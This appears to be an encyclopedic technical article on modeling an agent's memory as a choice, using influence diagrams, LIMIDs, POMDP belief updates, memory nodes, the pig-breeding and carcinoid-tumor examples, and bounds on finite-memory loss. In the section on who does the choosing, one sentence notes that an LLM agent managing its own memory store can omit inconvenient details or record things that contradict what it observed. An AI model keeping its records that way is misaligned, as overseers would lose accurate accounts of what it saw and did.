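# Modeling an agent's memory as an explicit decision variable

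## What it means to treat memory as a choice

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent's memory is the information it carries from one step to the next and can use in later decisions. Many standard models don't analyze memory because they assume the agent keeps everything it has seen and done. Others limit what the agent can carry, so someone must decide what it stores. Treating memory as a choice means making that decision part of the model and optimizing the rule for storing information together with the rule for acting.

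In *Agents and Environments*, a chapter of artint.info's online AI textbook, a delivery robot leaves a parcel somewhere while it goes to find a key. Suppose that when it has the key, its camera shows a corridor but no parcel. The right move now depends on the parcel's location, which the robot's sensors picked up some minutes ago but no longer detect. To head the right way, the robot must carry something that differs according to where the parcel is, such as a stored room number.

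### Influence diagrams and the no-forgetting assumption

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the form to the mid-1970s. The graph has three kinds of node. Chance nodes, drawn as circles or ovals, stand for uncertain quantities. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, stand for the agent's choices, and value nodes, drawn as diamonds, stand for the payoffs it wants to maximize. An arrow into a chance node marks a probabilistic dependence, and an arrow into a value node marks something the payoff depends on. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value at the arrow's tail when it decides.

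The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* gives an example in *Sequential Decisions* of an agent deciding whether to take an umbrella. The agent can't see the weather but does see the forecast, which is represented by an arrow from the forecast to the decision. Rain has probability 0.3. The forecast is sunny, cloudy or rainy with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a dry day, and 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6 on a wet one. Leaving the umbrella at home has a utility of 100 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while taking it has a utility of 20 if it stays dry and 70 if it rains. The best rule is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy, which gives an expected utility of 77. Without the arrow, the agent should always leave the umbrella at home, for an expected utility of 70.

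If the agent hears the forecast at breakfast and decides at noon, the diagram looks the same, but the arrow from the forecast to the decision now assumes that the agent still remembers the forecast at noon.

Influence diagrams traditionally assume that an agent never forgets. Under this no-forgetting assumption, decisions come in a fixed order, and each one has an arrow from every earlier decision and from everything known at an earlier decision. In one textbook's fire-alarm example, an agent hears a report of people leaving a building, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call the fire department. When it decides whether to call, it still knows the original report, whether it checked, and what it saw.

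In *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks*, Zhang (1994) explains the rationale for assuming that information available earlier should be available later: people do not destroy information on purpose. But Zhang wanted to lift this assumption because some earlier information is irrelevant to a later decision, and several cooperating decision makers may be unable to tell each other everything. The agent may also be a robot with a few bits of memory, or one that runs long enough to fill any memory it has.

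Remembering everything also takes more computation. Zhang cites a medical problem with ten time points and six items of information at each. By the last decision, the agent has seen sixty items and made nine earlier decisions, so even if every variable is yes-or-no, a full decision table needs 2^69 entries. If the decision may depend only on the current time point and the one before, the table shrinks to 2^13, or 8,192, entries.

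In 2001, Lauritzen and Nilsson's *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* named the relaxed diagram the limited memory influence diagram, or LIMID, which is now its usual name. When an agent makes a decision in a LIMID, it knows exactly the variables that have an arrow into that decision. If the modeler draws no arrow from last month's test result to the decision, the agent does not know that result when it decides.

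In their example, a breeder raises a pig for four months, during which it may catch a disease. A healthy pig then sells for 1,000 Danish kroner and a sick one for 300. At each of three monthly visits, a vet runs a test that is positive for 80% of sick pigs and 10% of healthy ones, and can treat the pig with an injection for 100 kroner. A breeder who keeps full records on every pig can earn an expected 729 kroner per pig. A breeder who keeps no records and knows only the pig's age and today's test result can earn an expected 727 by never treating in the first month and treating after any positive test in later months.

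So in this invented case the records are worth two kroner a pig. Knowing the pig's age is worth more, since a breeder who applied the same deterministic rule at every visit could do no better than 718, by treating on every positive test. The age is also information carried from one visit to the next, though it is easy to overlook because it is built into the model.

### Histories and beliefs

The breeder with full records faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP has a hidden state (sick or healthy), actions (inject or not), observations that depend on the state (the test result) and a reward. The hidden state changes from step to step with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a constant factor per step.

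An agent can do no better than to base its choices on the full history of its observations and actions, because anything else it could compute from its experience is a function of that history. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) notes that when an agent has the full history, deterministic rules do as well as random ones.

The history holds more than the agent needs, however. It can replace the whole record with its belief, the probability it assigns to each hidden state given everything observed and done. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, credit Åström with the proof, in 1965, that the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one b′:

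b′(s′) = P(o | a, s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum moves the old belief forward one step, and the first factor weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Once the agent has b′, it can discard the observation.

In Lauritzen and Nilsson's example, keeping records changes which pigs the breeder treats. A pig is sick in the first month with probability 0.10, and a positive test raises that to 0.47. If the breeder does not treat the pig, the risk of new infection raises the probability to 0.53 by the second month, and a second positive test raises it to 0.90. If the first test was negative, a positive test in the second month gives a probability of only 0.69. The best strategy with records is to inject the pig at 0.90 but not the one at 0.69. A breeder without records cannot tell the two pigs apart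 and injects both.

The belief loses nothing because it always meets two conditions that Sinha and Mahajan give as enough for any summary of the history. Together with the chosen action, the summary must predict both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history would. They call such a summary an information state, and show that an agent can plan as if it were the fully visible state of the world, at no loss. A window of the last few observations is generally not an information state, because something just outside the window may still help predict what comes next.

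In general, neither the history nor the belief fits in a finite memory of fixed size. The history grows at every step, and Bernstein and colleagues point out that a plan that branches on it becomes an infinitely tall tree when the problem has no end. The belief keeps the same number of components, but these vary continuously, while a memory of B bits has only 2^B states. Rounding the belief is often harmless in a problem like the pig's, where one number is enough. But a world described by n yes-or-no facts has 2^n hidden states, so the belief needs nearly as many numbers, and Åström's guarantee no longer applies once the belief is rounded. Some problems are easy exceptions. A problem that stops after a few steps has finitely many histories, and in some endless problems the belief takes only a few values. For the general case, Bernstein and colleagues, who study teams of agents, warn that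 an optimal policy may need infinitely many memory states, though finitely many can bring the agents as close to optimal as desired.

Another drawback of the belief is that computing it requires the transition and observation probabilities, which an agent still learning how its world works does not have.

### The write-and-act loop

An agent with limited memory can still follow a simple cycle. At step t it holds a memory state m and receives an observation o. It draws an action from one rule and its next memory state from another:

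aₜ ~ act(mₜ, oₜ)

mₜ₊₁ ~ write(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Then the next observation arrives and the cycle repeats. The agent can know about the past only through m. In their textbook's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 19.1*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) attach a question to each rule: what should the agent remember, and what should it do?

Both rules may be random. Randomizing can help a forgetful agent, although an agent with full recall gains nothing from it. Sinha and Mahajan describe a problem with three hidden states and two actions in which the agent observes nothing and has a single memory state, so every step looks the same to it. The best rule that stays the same at every step takes the second action with probability of about 0.39, and it outperforms both deterministic ones. Bernstein and colleagues offer the intuition that randomness lets an agent break out of an undesirable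 loop it cannot remember being in. The advantage disappears if the action rule can change with the time step, because the time step then serves as part of the agent's memory.

Formulations of the loop differ slightly. artint.info has a function *remember* that takes the old memory and the new percept but not the action. This works when the action rule is deterministic, because the action can then be recomputed from the old memory and the percept. If the action is drawn at random, it has to be a separate input. The same chapter calls any memory content a "belief state", whereas in the POMDP literature the term means the probability distribution. In Sinha and Mahajan's formulation, the agent updates its memory with each new observation before acting, and the action depends on the memory alone. This matters when counting memory states: with only one, an agent that follows act(m, o) can still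 respond to the current observation, but an agent in their formulation cannot respond to anything.

Very different machines fit the loop. In the simplest, m is one of a few labels, and two lookup tables give the action and the next label for every combination of inputs. A pair of rules with finitely many labels is called a finite-state controller. In a recurrent neural network, m is a vector of numbers, and the network's weights determine both how the vector changes and which action the network outputs.

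For a language model with a notes file, m is the text of the file, the observation is the latest message or tool result, and the model both replies and edits the file. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes such agents in nearly the same way, but adds a function that fetches only the relevant part of the memory before the model acts. That function can count as part of the action rule. Any earlier conversation still in the model's context window also belongs to m, so a model without a notes file still has a memory. Its write rule appends each new turn until the window is full.

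Du compares the stored text to a belief. The comparison fits the text's purpose, but nothing guarantees that the text meets the two conditions for an information state. Du also warns that one bad write can corrupt the store for many steps afterwards.

### Assumed, fixed or chosen

The write rule can enter a model in three ways. The first is to assume that the agent loses nothing relevant, as in the no-forgetting assumption and in any analysis based on full histories or exact beliefs. The write rule is then fixed as "append everything" or "apply Bayes' rule", and the modeler only has to find the action rule.

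The modeler can instead fix a summary by hand, often a window of the last few observations and actions. The artint.info chapter has a household agent that buys toilet paper when the price falls well below its recent average. To track the exact 20-day average, the agent has to keep 20 prices. A running estimate needs only one number, but it gives more weight to recent prices. The modeler picks one of these and then looks for a good buying rule that uses it. A LIMID like the pig breeder's also fixes memory by hand, since the modeler decides which arrows to leave out.

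The write rule can also be an unknown, solved for along with the action rule. Sinha and Mahajan distinguish two problems. One is to find the best policy for a given update function, and the other is to find the best update function and policy for a given set of memory states.

The umbrella problem is small enough to show the difference. Give the agent one bit to carry from breakfast to noon. There are three ways to sort three forecasts into two groups:

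| What the bit records | Best action rule at noon | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy, or anything else | Take the umbrella if rainy | 77 |
| Sunny, or anything else | Take the umbrella unless sunny | 71.05 |
| Cloudy, or anything else | Always leave it | 70 |

Solving for the write rule, which determines what the agent stores, gives 77 with one bit of memory. Assuming full memory also gives 77, but it doesn't show that one bit is enough. If the modeler instead chooses by hand what the bit stores, the result can be anywhere from 77 down to 70, which is what the agent gets with no memory.

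It also shows why the two rules have to be found together. An agent that stores nothing and always leaves the umbrella at home gains nothing from changing only its write rule, because its action rule ignores the bit. Changing only the action rule doesn't help either, because the bit is always the same. The agent stays at 70 unless both rules change at once. Sinha and Mahajan trace this kind of difficulty to the loss of recall, because a single agent that forgets poses the same mathematical problem as a team whose members each see part of the evidence. Here the team members are the agent at breakfast and the agent at noon, and the bit is the only message between them.

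### Who does the choosing

A designer can choose the write rule before the agent starts, either by computing the best one from a model of the problem or, more often, by guessing. Du lists typical hand-written rules for language-model agents, such as summarizing after every so many turns or deleting records past a certain age. These rules are predictable and easy to debug, but they don't depend on what a particular record contains.

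Training can set the write rule instead. It adjusts a network's weights so that the behavior earns more reward, and the write rule changes as the weights do. Nobody needs to decide what a given memory state means, and it may be hard to find out afterwards.

Finally, the agent can choose while it runs. Some language-model agents have commands for adding to, searching or deleting from a store, and the model decides when to use them. Part of the action in the loop is then a memory action, which the action rule selects and the write rule carries out. This run-time choice still depends on an earlier one, because someone shaped the action rule by prompting or training the model. But a designer has to choose a rule that does well on average across possible situations, while the running agent can decide based on what it actually observes. It can therefore keep an odd detail that no general rule would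 have kept, but it can also omit something inconvenient or record something that contradicts the observation.

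## How to add a memory node to a decision diagram

Whoever chooses the write rule, the decision diagram represents it with a memory node, a variable that holds what the agent carries from one decision to the next. The node's possible values are the memory states, and its table specifies the write rule by giving the next state for each combination of inputs. In Lauritzen and Nilsson's pig problem, a memory node could represent a chalk mark on the pig, which the breeder makes or omits at one monthly visit and sees at the next.

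### The procedure

A modeler who starts from a diagram with full recall can add memory in five steps:

1. Choose the node's values. A chalk mark has two, present or absent, so it can separate past events into only two groups.
2. Choose its parents, the variables with arrows into it. These can be the agent's observations, its own actions and its earlier memory nodes.
3. Set the timing. The node must come after everything it records and before the decision that uses it. An agent that updates its memory at every step needs a new copy of the node at each one.
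4. Delete the arrows that the node replaces, and draw one from the node to the decision.
5. Fix the node's table by hand, or leave it for the solver to optimize.

With full records, the pig breeder's third decision has five incoming arrows, from the three tests and the two earlier treatment choices. To model a breeder whose only record is a chalk mark, the modeler deletes every arrow except the one from the third test, then adds one from the mark. The mark has a single incoming arrow, from the second test.

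Deleting an arrow removes information only in a LIMID, not in a diagram that assumes no forgetting.

### Fixing the table by hand

van Gerven and Díez (2010), in *A Markovian Model for Carcinoid Tumors*, fixed their memory tables by hand. Their model covers patients with a high-grade form of this tumor, which mostly occurs in the midgut. Every three months, a physician chooses between no chemotherapy, a reduced dose and a standard dose. Chemotherapy can shrink the tumor, but it can also cause severe bone-marrow depression, which can be fatal.

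The model repeats the same structure every quarter, and its arrows reach back at most one quarter. Without memory nodes, the physician's choice could not depend on anything older. van Gerven and Díez therefore added two:

- The bone-marrow node has two states. It starts at "no depression", switches to "depression" the first time the problem occurs, and stays there.
- The treatment node has four states, 0 to 3. It goes up by one after a quarter with chemotherapy and down by one after a quarter without, and it never leaves that range.

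The first node stores one fact in a single bit for any length of time. Its parents are its own previous value and the latest marrow finding. Van Gerven and Díez contrast this kind of flag with a window, which stores only the most recent results. For a test that can be positive, negative or not done, a window of three results needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, and it still loses each result after three steps.

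The treatment node shows why a modeler should run a few histories through a table before trusting its labels. Van Gerven and Díez describe state 2 as continued chemotherapy over the past two quarters. But a patient who has three quarters of treatment and then one without also ends up in state 2, so a physician who sees only the node can't distinguish this patient from one treated in both of the past two quarters.

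The physician who advised the project named three inputs to the chemotherapy decision: the patient's general health and the two memory nodes. Health has five levels short of death, so there are 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 situations and 3^40, or about 1.2 × 10^19, possible rules. The best rule that van Gerven and Díez found depended on general health and the bone-marrow node but not on the treatment node. The experts they worked with confirmed that they follow this rule in practice. If the modelers had known to leave out the arrow from the treatment node, they would have had only 3^10, or 59,049, rules to search.

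However, van Gerven and Díez could not have deleted the treatment node itself, because in their model past treatment also changes how well chemotherapy works and how it affects the patient's health. The node represents both part of the patient's condition and something the physician remembers, and only the physician's memory of it turned out to be unnecessary. That finding applies only to this four-state summary of past treatment, and they acknowledge that a different summary might have improved the policy.

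### Leaving the table to the solver

van Gerven and Díez could think of no algorithm for deciding how many memory variables a model needs or what each should mean. A year later, Wu, Kumar and Zilberstein (2011), in *Influence Diagrams With Memory States*, automated much of the work. Their algorithm takes an influence diagram with all its no-forgetting arrows and a number k, the number of states each memory node will have. It then adds a memory node Qᵢ for every decision Dᵢ except the first, and redraws the arrows:

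- Qᵢ receives arrows from the previous memory node, from the choice made at Dᵢ₋₂, and from everything the agent observed between Dᵢ₋₂ and Dᵢ₋₁.
- Dᵢ receives arrows from Qᵢ, from the choice made at Dᵢ₋₁, and from everything the agent has observed since then.

In the pig problem, Q₂ gets an arrow from the first test. The second decision and Q₃ both get arrows from Q₂, the first treatment choice and the second test. The third decision gets arrows from Q₃, the second treatment choice and the third test. The most recent action is thus linked to the next decision without passing through the memory node.

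Wu and colleagues illustrate the conversion with an oil prospector who decides whether to run a test, whether to drill, and how to sell the oil. The prospector knows nothing before the first decision, so the algorithm deletes Q₂, which would have no parents. Q₃ summarizes whether the prospector ran the test and what it showed. When choosing how to sell, the prospector sees Q₃, the drilling decision and some market information.

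The modeler doesn't say what any state of Q₃ means. Wu and colleagues class memory nodes as chance nodes, like the weather or a test result, but they include the nodes' tables in the policy and optimize them along with the action rules. In an ordinary influence diagram, a chance node's table describes the world, and the solver treats it as fixed. A modeler who draws Q₃ as a chance node in standard software therefore has to fill in its table, and the software won't optimize that table.

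One way to add a memory node is to draw it as a decision node in a limited-memory influence diagram (LIMID). Its parents are what the agent knows when it writes to memory, its alternatives are the possible memory states, and its decision rule determines which state the agent writes. If writing lowers the agent's utility, the modeler can attach a value node to represent the loss. This approach doesn't work under the no-forgetting assumption, because at every later decision the agent would still know everything it knew when it wrote.

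### Table sizes and equivalence to full recall

Wu and colleagues prove two propositions about the converted diagram. The first concerns the number of policy parameters, which are the table entries the solver must choose. Suppose no variable has more than d values and the agent learns at most I new things between decisions, counting its own last action. Then a decision's table has on the order of d^(I+1) · k entries, where k is the number of values the memory state can take. A memory node's table has on the order of d^I · k² entries, because it covers both the old and the new memory state. Neither size depends on the number of earlier decisions, whereas with full recall it would.

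Each decision adds its own tables, so the total number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The claim that the number stays fixed as decisions are added is true only of each individual table.

If the breeder made twelve monthly visits instead of three, the last decision with full records would depend on twelve tests and eleven earlier treatment choices, so its table would have 2^24, or about 16.8 million, entries. With two-state memory nodes, that table would have 16 entries, and the table for the memory node that feeds into the decision would have another 16.

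The second proposition is that the best policy for the converted diagram has the same expected utility as under full recall if every memory node has as many states as its parents have combinations of values. The proof takes the memory nodes in order. Q₂ has a separate state for everything the agent could have known at the first decision. Q₃ has a separate state for every combination of Q₂ and the new information, so it also preserves everything Q₂ preserved. The same reasoning applies to each later memory node.

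This guarantee eliminates the savings from the first proposition. In the twelve-visit problem, Q₂ needs two states and each later memory node needs four times as many as the one before, so Q₁₂ needs about 2.1 million. The last decision's table then has 2^24 entries, as many as with full records. The condition is also stricter than necessary. In the three-visit problem, it requires eight states at Q₃, but two are enough to achieve the full-recall value.

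Hansen, Shi and Kastrantas (2022), in *Strategy Graphs for Influence Diagrams*, instead start by solving the problem with full recall. They then draw the best strategy as a graph and merge branches that prescribe the same future behavior. The remaining branches show which distinctions the agent has to remember. In one of their examples, a robot in a maze usually needs only its latest observation. It needs memory only when the only wall it sees is to the west, because two places in the maze look like that. Applying the same merging to the pig problem leaves two branches at the third visit, one for each result of the second test.

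### What each bit is worth to the pig breeder

The reader needs a few more of Lauritzen and Nilsson's numbers to check these claims by hand. Over a month, a healthy pig falls sick with probability 0.20, or 0.10 if the vet has injected it. A sick pig stays sick with probability 0.90, or 0.50 after an injection. As before, an injection costs 100 kroner, a healthy pig sells for 1,000, and a sick one sells for 300.

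Let p be the probability that a pig is sick at the third visit, given what the breeder knows. Without an injection, the pig is sick at sale with probability 0.2 + 0.7p, so the expected price is 860 − 490p. With an injection, the probability is 0.1 + 0.4p, and the expected price minus the cost of the drug is 830 − 280p. The breeder should inject when p is above 1/7, or about 0.143.

The breeder can record the result of the first test for use at the second visit, the result of the second test for use at the third visit, both, or neither. The breeder always knows the pig's age but keeps no other record. In all four cases, it is best not to inject in the first month.

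| Results carried forward | Inject in month 2 if | Inject in month 3 if | Expected kroner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Second test positive | Third test positive | 726.8 |
| First test only | Second test positive | Third test positive | 726.8 |
| Second test only | Never | Second or third test positive | 728.9 |
| Both | First and second tests positive | Second or third test positive | 729.2 |

Decision Programming's *Pig Breeding* documentation confirms the first row, with the same rules and an expected value of 726.8121. Lauritzen and Nilsson correctly report 729 for full records, which matches the last row, but their text gives a different rule for the third month. It says to inject if the third test is positive or if the first two both were. With their numbers, that rule earns only 725.9 instead of 729, and the breeder can earn more than that with no records.

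The second test result is worth recording because it lets the breeder delay the injection. An injection in month 3 raises the sale price more than one in month 2, whose effect partly wears off before the sale. Without a record, waiting is too risky, because the third test misses a fifth of sick pigs and the breeder would no longer have the second result. If the breeder marks a pig that tests positive in month 2, they can wait and inject it in month 3 whatever the third test shows.

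As in the umbrella problem, the write rule and the action rule have to change together. If the breeder keeps injecting after a positive second test, the mark adds nothing. An injected pig that then tests negative is sick with probability 0.129, just below the threshold, so the breeder would not inject it with or without the mark. If the breeder stops injecting in month 2 but ignores the mark in month 3, the expected value falls to 723.6. A solver that improves one rule at a time can therefore stop at 726.8, where the mark appears worthless.

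The most the breeder should pay for one bit is the best expected value with that bit minus the best expected value without it, holding the other bits fixed. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) applies the same subtraction to two influence diagrams that differ in one observation, and cautions that the difference only approximates the true price. The difference is exact here because the breeder maximizes expected money and each krone paid lowers every outcome by one krone.

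Remembering the second test's result is worth up to 2.12 kroner per pig to a breeder who remembers nothing else, and 2.41 to one who already remembers the first result. Remembering the first result is worth nothing on its own, and 0.29 to a breeder who also remembers the second. The value of remembering each result therefore depends on whether the breeder remembers the other, although the pair is worth 2.41 whichever one the breeder pays to remember first. If each costs the same to remember, the breeder should pay for both when that cost is below 0.29 kroner, only the second when it is between 0.29 and 2.12, and neither when it is above 2.12.

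The conclusion also depends on what the breeder pays for. The last row of the table has two memory nodes, but one chalk mark can serve for both. After the second decision, the breeder no longer needs the first result and can wipe off the old mark to record the new one. A breeder who pays for the ability to mark a pig, rather than for each result recorded, should therefore pay up to 2.41 kroner. If the breeder pays only when making a mark, and records only the second result, 28.9% of pigs get a mark, and each mark is worth up to 7.35 kroner.

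The same example shows what can go wrong with a fixed table. Suppose the breeder carries the first result to the second visit on a chalk mark and then has to decide what the mark should show at the third visit. Here are three possible write rules, each with two states and the same inputs:

| What the mark shows at the third visit | Expected kroner |
|---|---|
| The first test was positive | 726.8 |
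| Either test was positive | 728.7 |
| The second test was positive | 729.2 |

The middle rule never resets, like the bone-marrow flag in the carcinoid model. That suits a lasting vulnerability, but a pig can recover. The rule groups pigs that tested positive and then negative with those that most need an injection, so the breeder injects some that should be left alone. If the solver also optimized the table, it would pick the last rule, because no write rule can earn more than full recall.

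The breeder who uses that rule still forgets. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines perfect recall as having had the same sequence of earlier information and made the same earlier choices in any two situations that the agent can't tell apart when it decides. At the third visit, a pig that tested positive twice and one that tested positive only the second time carry the same mark, although the breeder could tell them apart a month earlier. The breeder therefore lacks perfect recall, but loses no money because both pigs should get the same treatment.

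The breeder does meet a weaker condition in the same paper, "no absentmindedness", which requires that no course of events bring the agent twice to the same information set (a group of situations the agent can't distinguish). The breeder knows the pig's age, which is enough to tell the three visits apart. The carcinoid rule doesn't meet the condition, because it doesn't distinguish between two quarters in which a patient has the same health and history.

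### Modeling errors

A common mistake is to add the memory node but leave an old arrow in place, such as the one from the second test to the third decision. The breeder can then read the result directly and has no use for the mark. The model shows no difference between a good write rule and a random one, and the modeler may wrongly conclude that memory has no value.

Lauritzen and Nilsson provide a test for detecting this from the graph alone. They call an arrow into a decision nonrequisite if, once the agent knows the decision's other inputs and its own choice, the variable at the arrow's tail gives no further information about any payoff the decision can affect. The modeler can delete a nonrequisite arrow without loss. With the old arrow in place, the arrow from the mark is nonrequisite, because the mark depends only on a test result that the breeder already sees. Once the modeler deletes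 the old arrow, the arrow from the mark becomes requisite.

A memory can pass the test and still be worthless. For example, if the breeder carries only the first result to the second decision, the arrow for that result is requisite but adds nothing to the expected value. The graph shows only that the information could matter for some set of numbers.

A decision can also use the old information without an explicit arrow, because the no-forgetting assumption still applies, as Hansen and colleagues explain. Software that follows this convention will solve the breeder's problem with full records no matter how many arrows the modeler has deleted. An expected value of 729.2 for the version without memory would show that the software is still using full records.

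A modeler can also overstate the value of memory by letting the memory node depend on something the agent never observes. If the arrow into the mark comes from the pig's actual health in month 2 instead of from the test, the calculated earnings are 731.6 kroner, more than the breeder could earn by remembering everything. No memory can do better than full recall, so a result above that limit means the model is using information the breeder never observed.

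Software may not prevent a policy from depending on variables the agent can't observe. Van Gerven and Díez point out that their own algorithms allow such policies, although nobody could follow them. Their bone-marrow node avoids the problem because they assume that routine laboratory tests reveal each patient's marrow status. A node that recorded tumor mass would have the problem, since their model treats tumor mass as unobservable. The modeler should therefore trace every input to a memory node back to something the agent has seen or done.

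An earlier action can also reveal something the agent was supposed to forget. Suppose the breeder has no mark but can see at the third visit whether the pig had an injection in month 2. If the breeder injects exactly the pigs that test positive, the injection record reveals the second result. The conversion by Wu and colleagues always keeps the arrow from the last action to the next decision. This is reasonable when the goal is to approximate full recall, but it gives each decision more information than the k memory states can carry.

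With the pig problem's original numbers, this leak is worth nothing because the probability of 0.129 is just below the threshold, which is also why the mark is useless to a breeder who injects in month 2. If the drug cost 95 kroner instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.119. The breeder would then give a second injection to a pig that had one in month 2, even if its third test was negative, and seeing the earlier injection would be worth 0.36 kroner per pig. To make the mark the only memory, a modeler has to delete the arrows from both the earlier treatment and the earlier test.

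## How many memory states are needed and what they are worth

The pig breeder does as well with one chalk mark as with full records because, by the third visit, the first test result no longer affects the best treatment. In general, any agent's memory has to distinguish two histories only when they call for different actions, either now or after some later observation.

The delivery robot, for example, has to remember where it left the parcel while it fetches the key, because its later route depends on that location. If its camera showed the parcel once it had the key, it could use that observation instead of remembering the location.

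Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, measure what an agent loses when its memory is too small. Let V* be the highest expected discounted reward that an agent can earn with full recall, and V(B) the highest it can earn with B bits, or at most 2^B memory states. The loss is:

D(B) = V* − V(B)

If D(B) is zero, 2^B memory states are enough. Otherwise, D(B) is the unavoidable loss from the memory limit, and the most that extra memory could recover. Kutay and colleagues let the write rule and the action rule change from step to step, so the agent doesn't need any bits to track the time.

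### A lower bound on the loss

Computing D(B) exactly requires finding the best B-bit controller, which is usually hard. Kutay and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on loss that holds for every B-bit controller.

The bound starts from a set of critical situations. The analyst sorts some of the agent's possible beliefs into N labeled groups and ignores the rest. Whatever the agent currently observes, each label must have a different best action, and any other action must lower expected reward by at least η, even if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. Kutay and colleagues call such a sorting a decision witness. In a critical situation, the agent must infer the label from its memory and current observation, or it loses at least η.

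For any time step t and discount factor γ, the bound is:

loss ≥ γᵗ × η × P(critical) × (H − I − 1) / log₂ N

The last factor counts as zero if it is negative. Apart from the discounting, the bound has three factors:

- **The action gap, η.** If the second-best action is nearly as good as the best, confusing two situations costs little.
- **The frequency, P(critical).** This is the probability that the agent is in one of the labeled groups at step t. A confusion that can rarely arise also costs little.
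- **The remaining ambiguity.** H is the agent's uncertainty about the label, in bits, after it sees the current observation. I is the part of this uncertainty that the best B-bit summary of the history could remove, which is at most B. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts what is left into a minimum probability of error.

If the current observation already reveals the label, H is zero, and so is the bound. The analyst can add the bounds for different time steps, because the total loss is a discounted sum of the losses at each step.

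The bound has two practical weaknesses. The agent's own actions may affect how often critical situations arise, so a bound on D(B) has to use the controller for which the right-hand side is smallest. The −1 also makes the bound loose when there are few labels, and there can't be more labels than actions. In a problem with only two actions, like the pig breeder's, H is at most one bit, so the formula always gives zero, even when forgetting hurts performance.

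### Tracking a position

Kutay and colleagues give an example in which the exact loss is easy to compute. An agent moves at random around a ring of 16 positions and earns 1 each time it correctly names its current position. With probability 0.2, a beacon shows the position. Otherwise, the agent gets an odometry reading, which shows how far it has just moved but not where it is. The first observation is always a beacon, no reading ever fails, and the discount factor is 0.9. With full recall, the agent is always right and earns a discounted total of 10.

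When there is no beacon, the agent has to combine the odometry reading with its memory. For any given reading, an agent with 2^B memory states can give at most 2^B different answers. All 16 positions are equally likely, so it is right with probability of at most 2^B/16. The best value is therefore:

V(B) = 1 + 9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 2^B/16)

The 1 comes from the first beacon, and the 9 is the combined discount weight of all later steps. The last column shows the general formula with Fano's inequality applied to the same problem.

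| Bits | What the agent stores | Chance of being right without a beacon | V(B) | D(B) | Lower bound from the general formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 1/16 | 3.25 | 6.75 | 5.4 |
| 1 | Whether its position is odd or even | 1/8 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 2 | The remainder after dividing by 4 | 1/4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | The remainder after dividing by 8 | 1/2 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 4 | Its position | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

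Storing whether the position is odd or even is a good use of a single bit because the agent can always update it correctly, since it flips only on odd moves. If the bit instead recorded which half of the ring the agent is in, it could become wrong after a few moves, because the agent might cross the boundary without knowing it. A good write rule therefore stores something the agent can keep up to date using only the stored value and the next observation.

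In this example, the action gap is 1 and the agent is in a critical situation 80% of the time after the first step. Kutay and colleagues replace Fano's inequality with the counting argument above, which gives an ambiguity of 1 − 2^B/16 and a lower bound exactly equal to D(B). The general formula is much weaker and can't rule out that three bits are enough, even though an agent with three bits loses more than a third of the achievable reward.

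### Choosing which beliefs to store

The lower bound suggests that a designer should use the available memory states to separate beliefs that call for different actions. Kutay and colleagues turn this into a design method called RECAP, which requires a model of the problem. Each memory state stands for one belief in a fixed list of at most 2^B. These are beliefs about the hidden state just before the next observation arrives, because the agent has to store its memory before it sees that observation. At each step, the controller does the following:

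1. It looks up the belief for its current memory state and updates it with the new observation, using Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the action that a planning algorithm recommends for the updated belief.
3. It uses the model to predict its belief at the next step.
4. It finds the closest belief on the list and stores that belief's number.

Before the update, the controller also mixes a small amount of a uniform distribution into the stored belief, so that no possible observation has zero probability.

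RECAP builds the list from beliefs that come up when it simulates the problem. It starts with a widely spaced selection and tries replacing one belief at a time, keeping a replacement only if it improves a score. The score gives 50% of its weight to the reward lost by acting on the stored belief instead of the exact one, 30% to how far the stored belief drifts from the exact one after an update, and 20% to how closely the list covers the simulated beliefs.

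Kutay and colleagues tested RECAP with two to four bits of memory on 11 small benchmark problems with 4 to 39 hidden states. They compared it with six other methods that used the same planner and the same number of memory states. Five of these, like RECAP, stored beliefs from a list. Each built its list differently: one spaced the beliefs widely, one minimized the average distance to the simulated beliefs, one grouped beliefs with similar action values, one grouped beliefs with similar next-step predictions, and one sampled beliefs without any simulation. The sixth stored a window of recent observations.

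RECAP had the highest average reward on five problems, tied for the highest on four and came second on two. The table shows six of the problems and the planner's reward when it used the full belief.

| Problem | Bits | RECAP | Best other method | Window | Full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint inspection | 2 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| Shuttle docking | 3 | 32.94 | 28.23 | 0.00 | 32.94 |
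| Server load | 3 | 272.62 | 275.60 | −108.57 | 290.10 |
| Noisy corridor | 3 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 3.71 | 1.48 | 0.61 | 3.73 |
| Two-level grid | 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.08 |

RECAP's largest leads were on the shuttle and the two grids, where observations reveal little about the agent's location. In the 4 × 4 grid, the agent gets no signal except at the goal, so it has to keep track of its own position. On the two-level grid, RECAP earned six times as much as the next-best method but less than a third as much as an agent using the full belief. Sixteen memory states may be too few for that problem, or RECAP may have chosen the wrong 16 beliefs, but the experiment doesn't show which.

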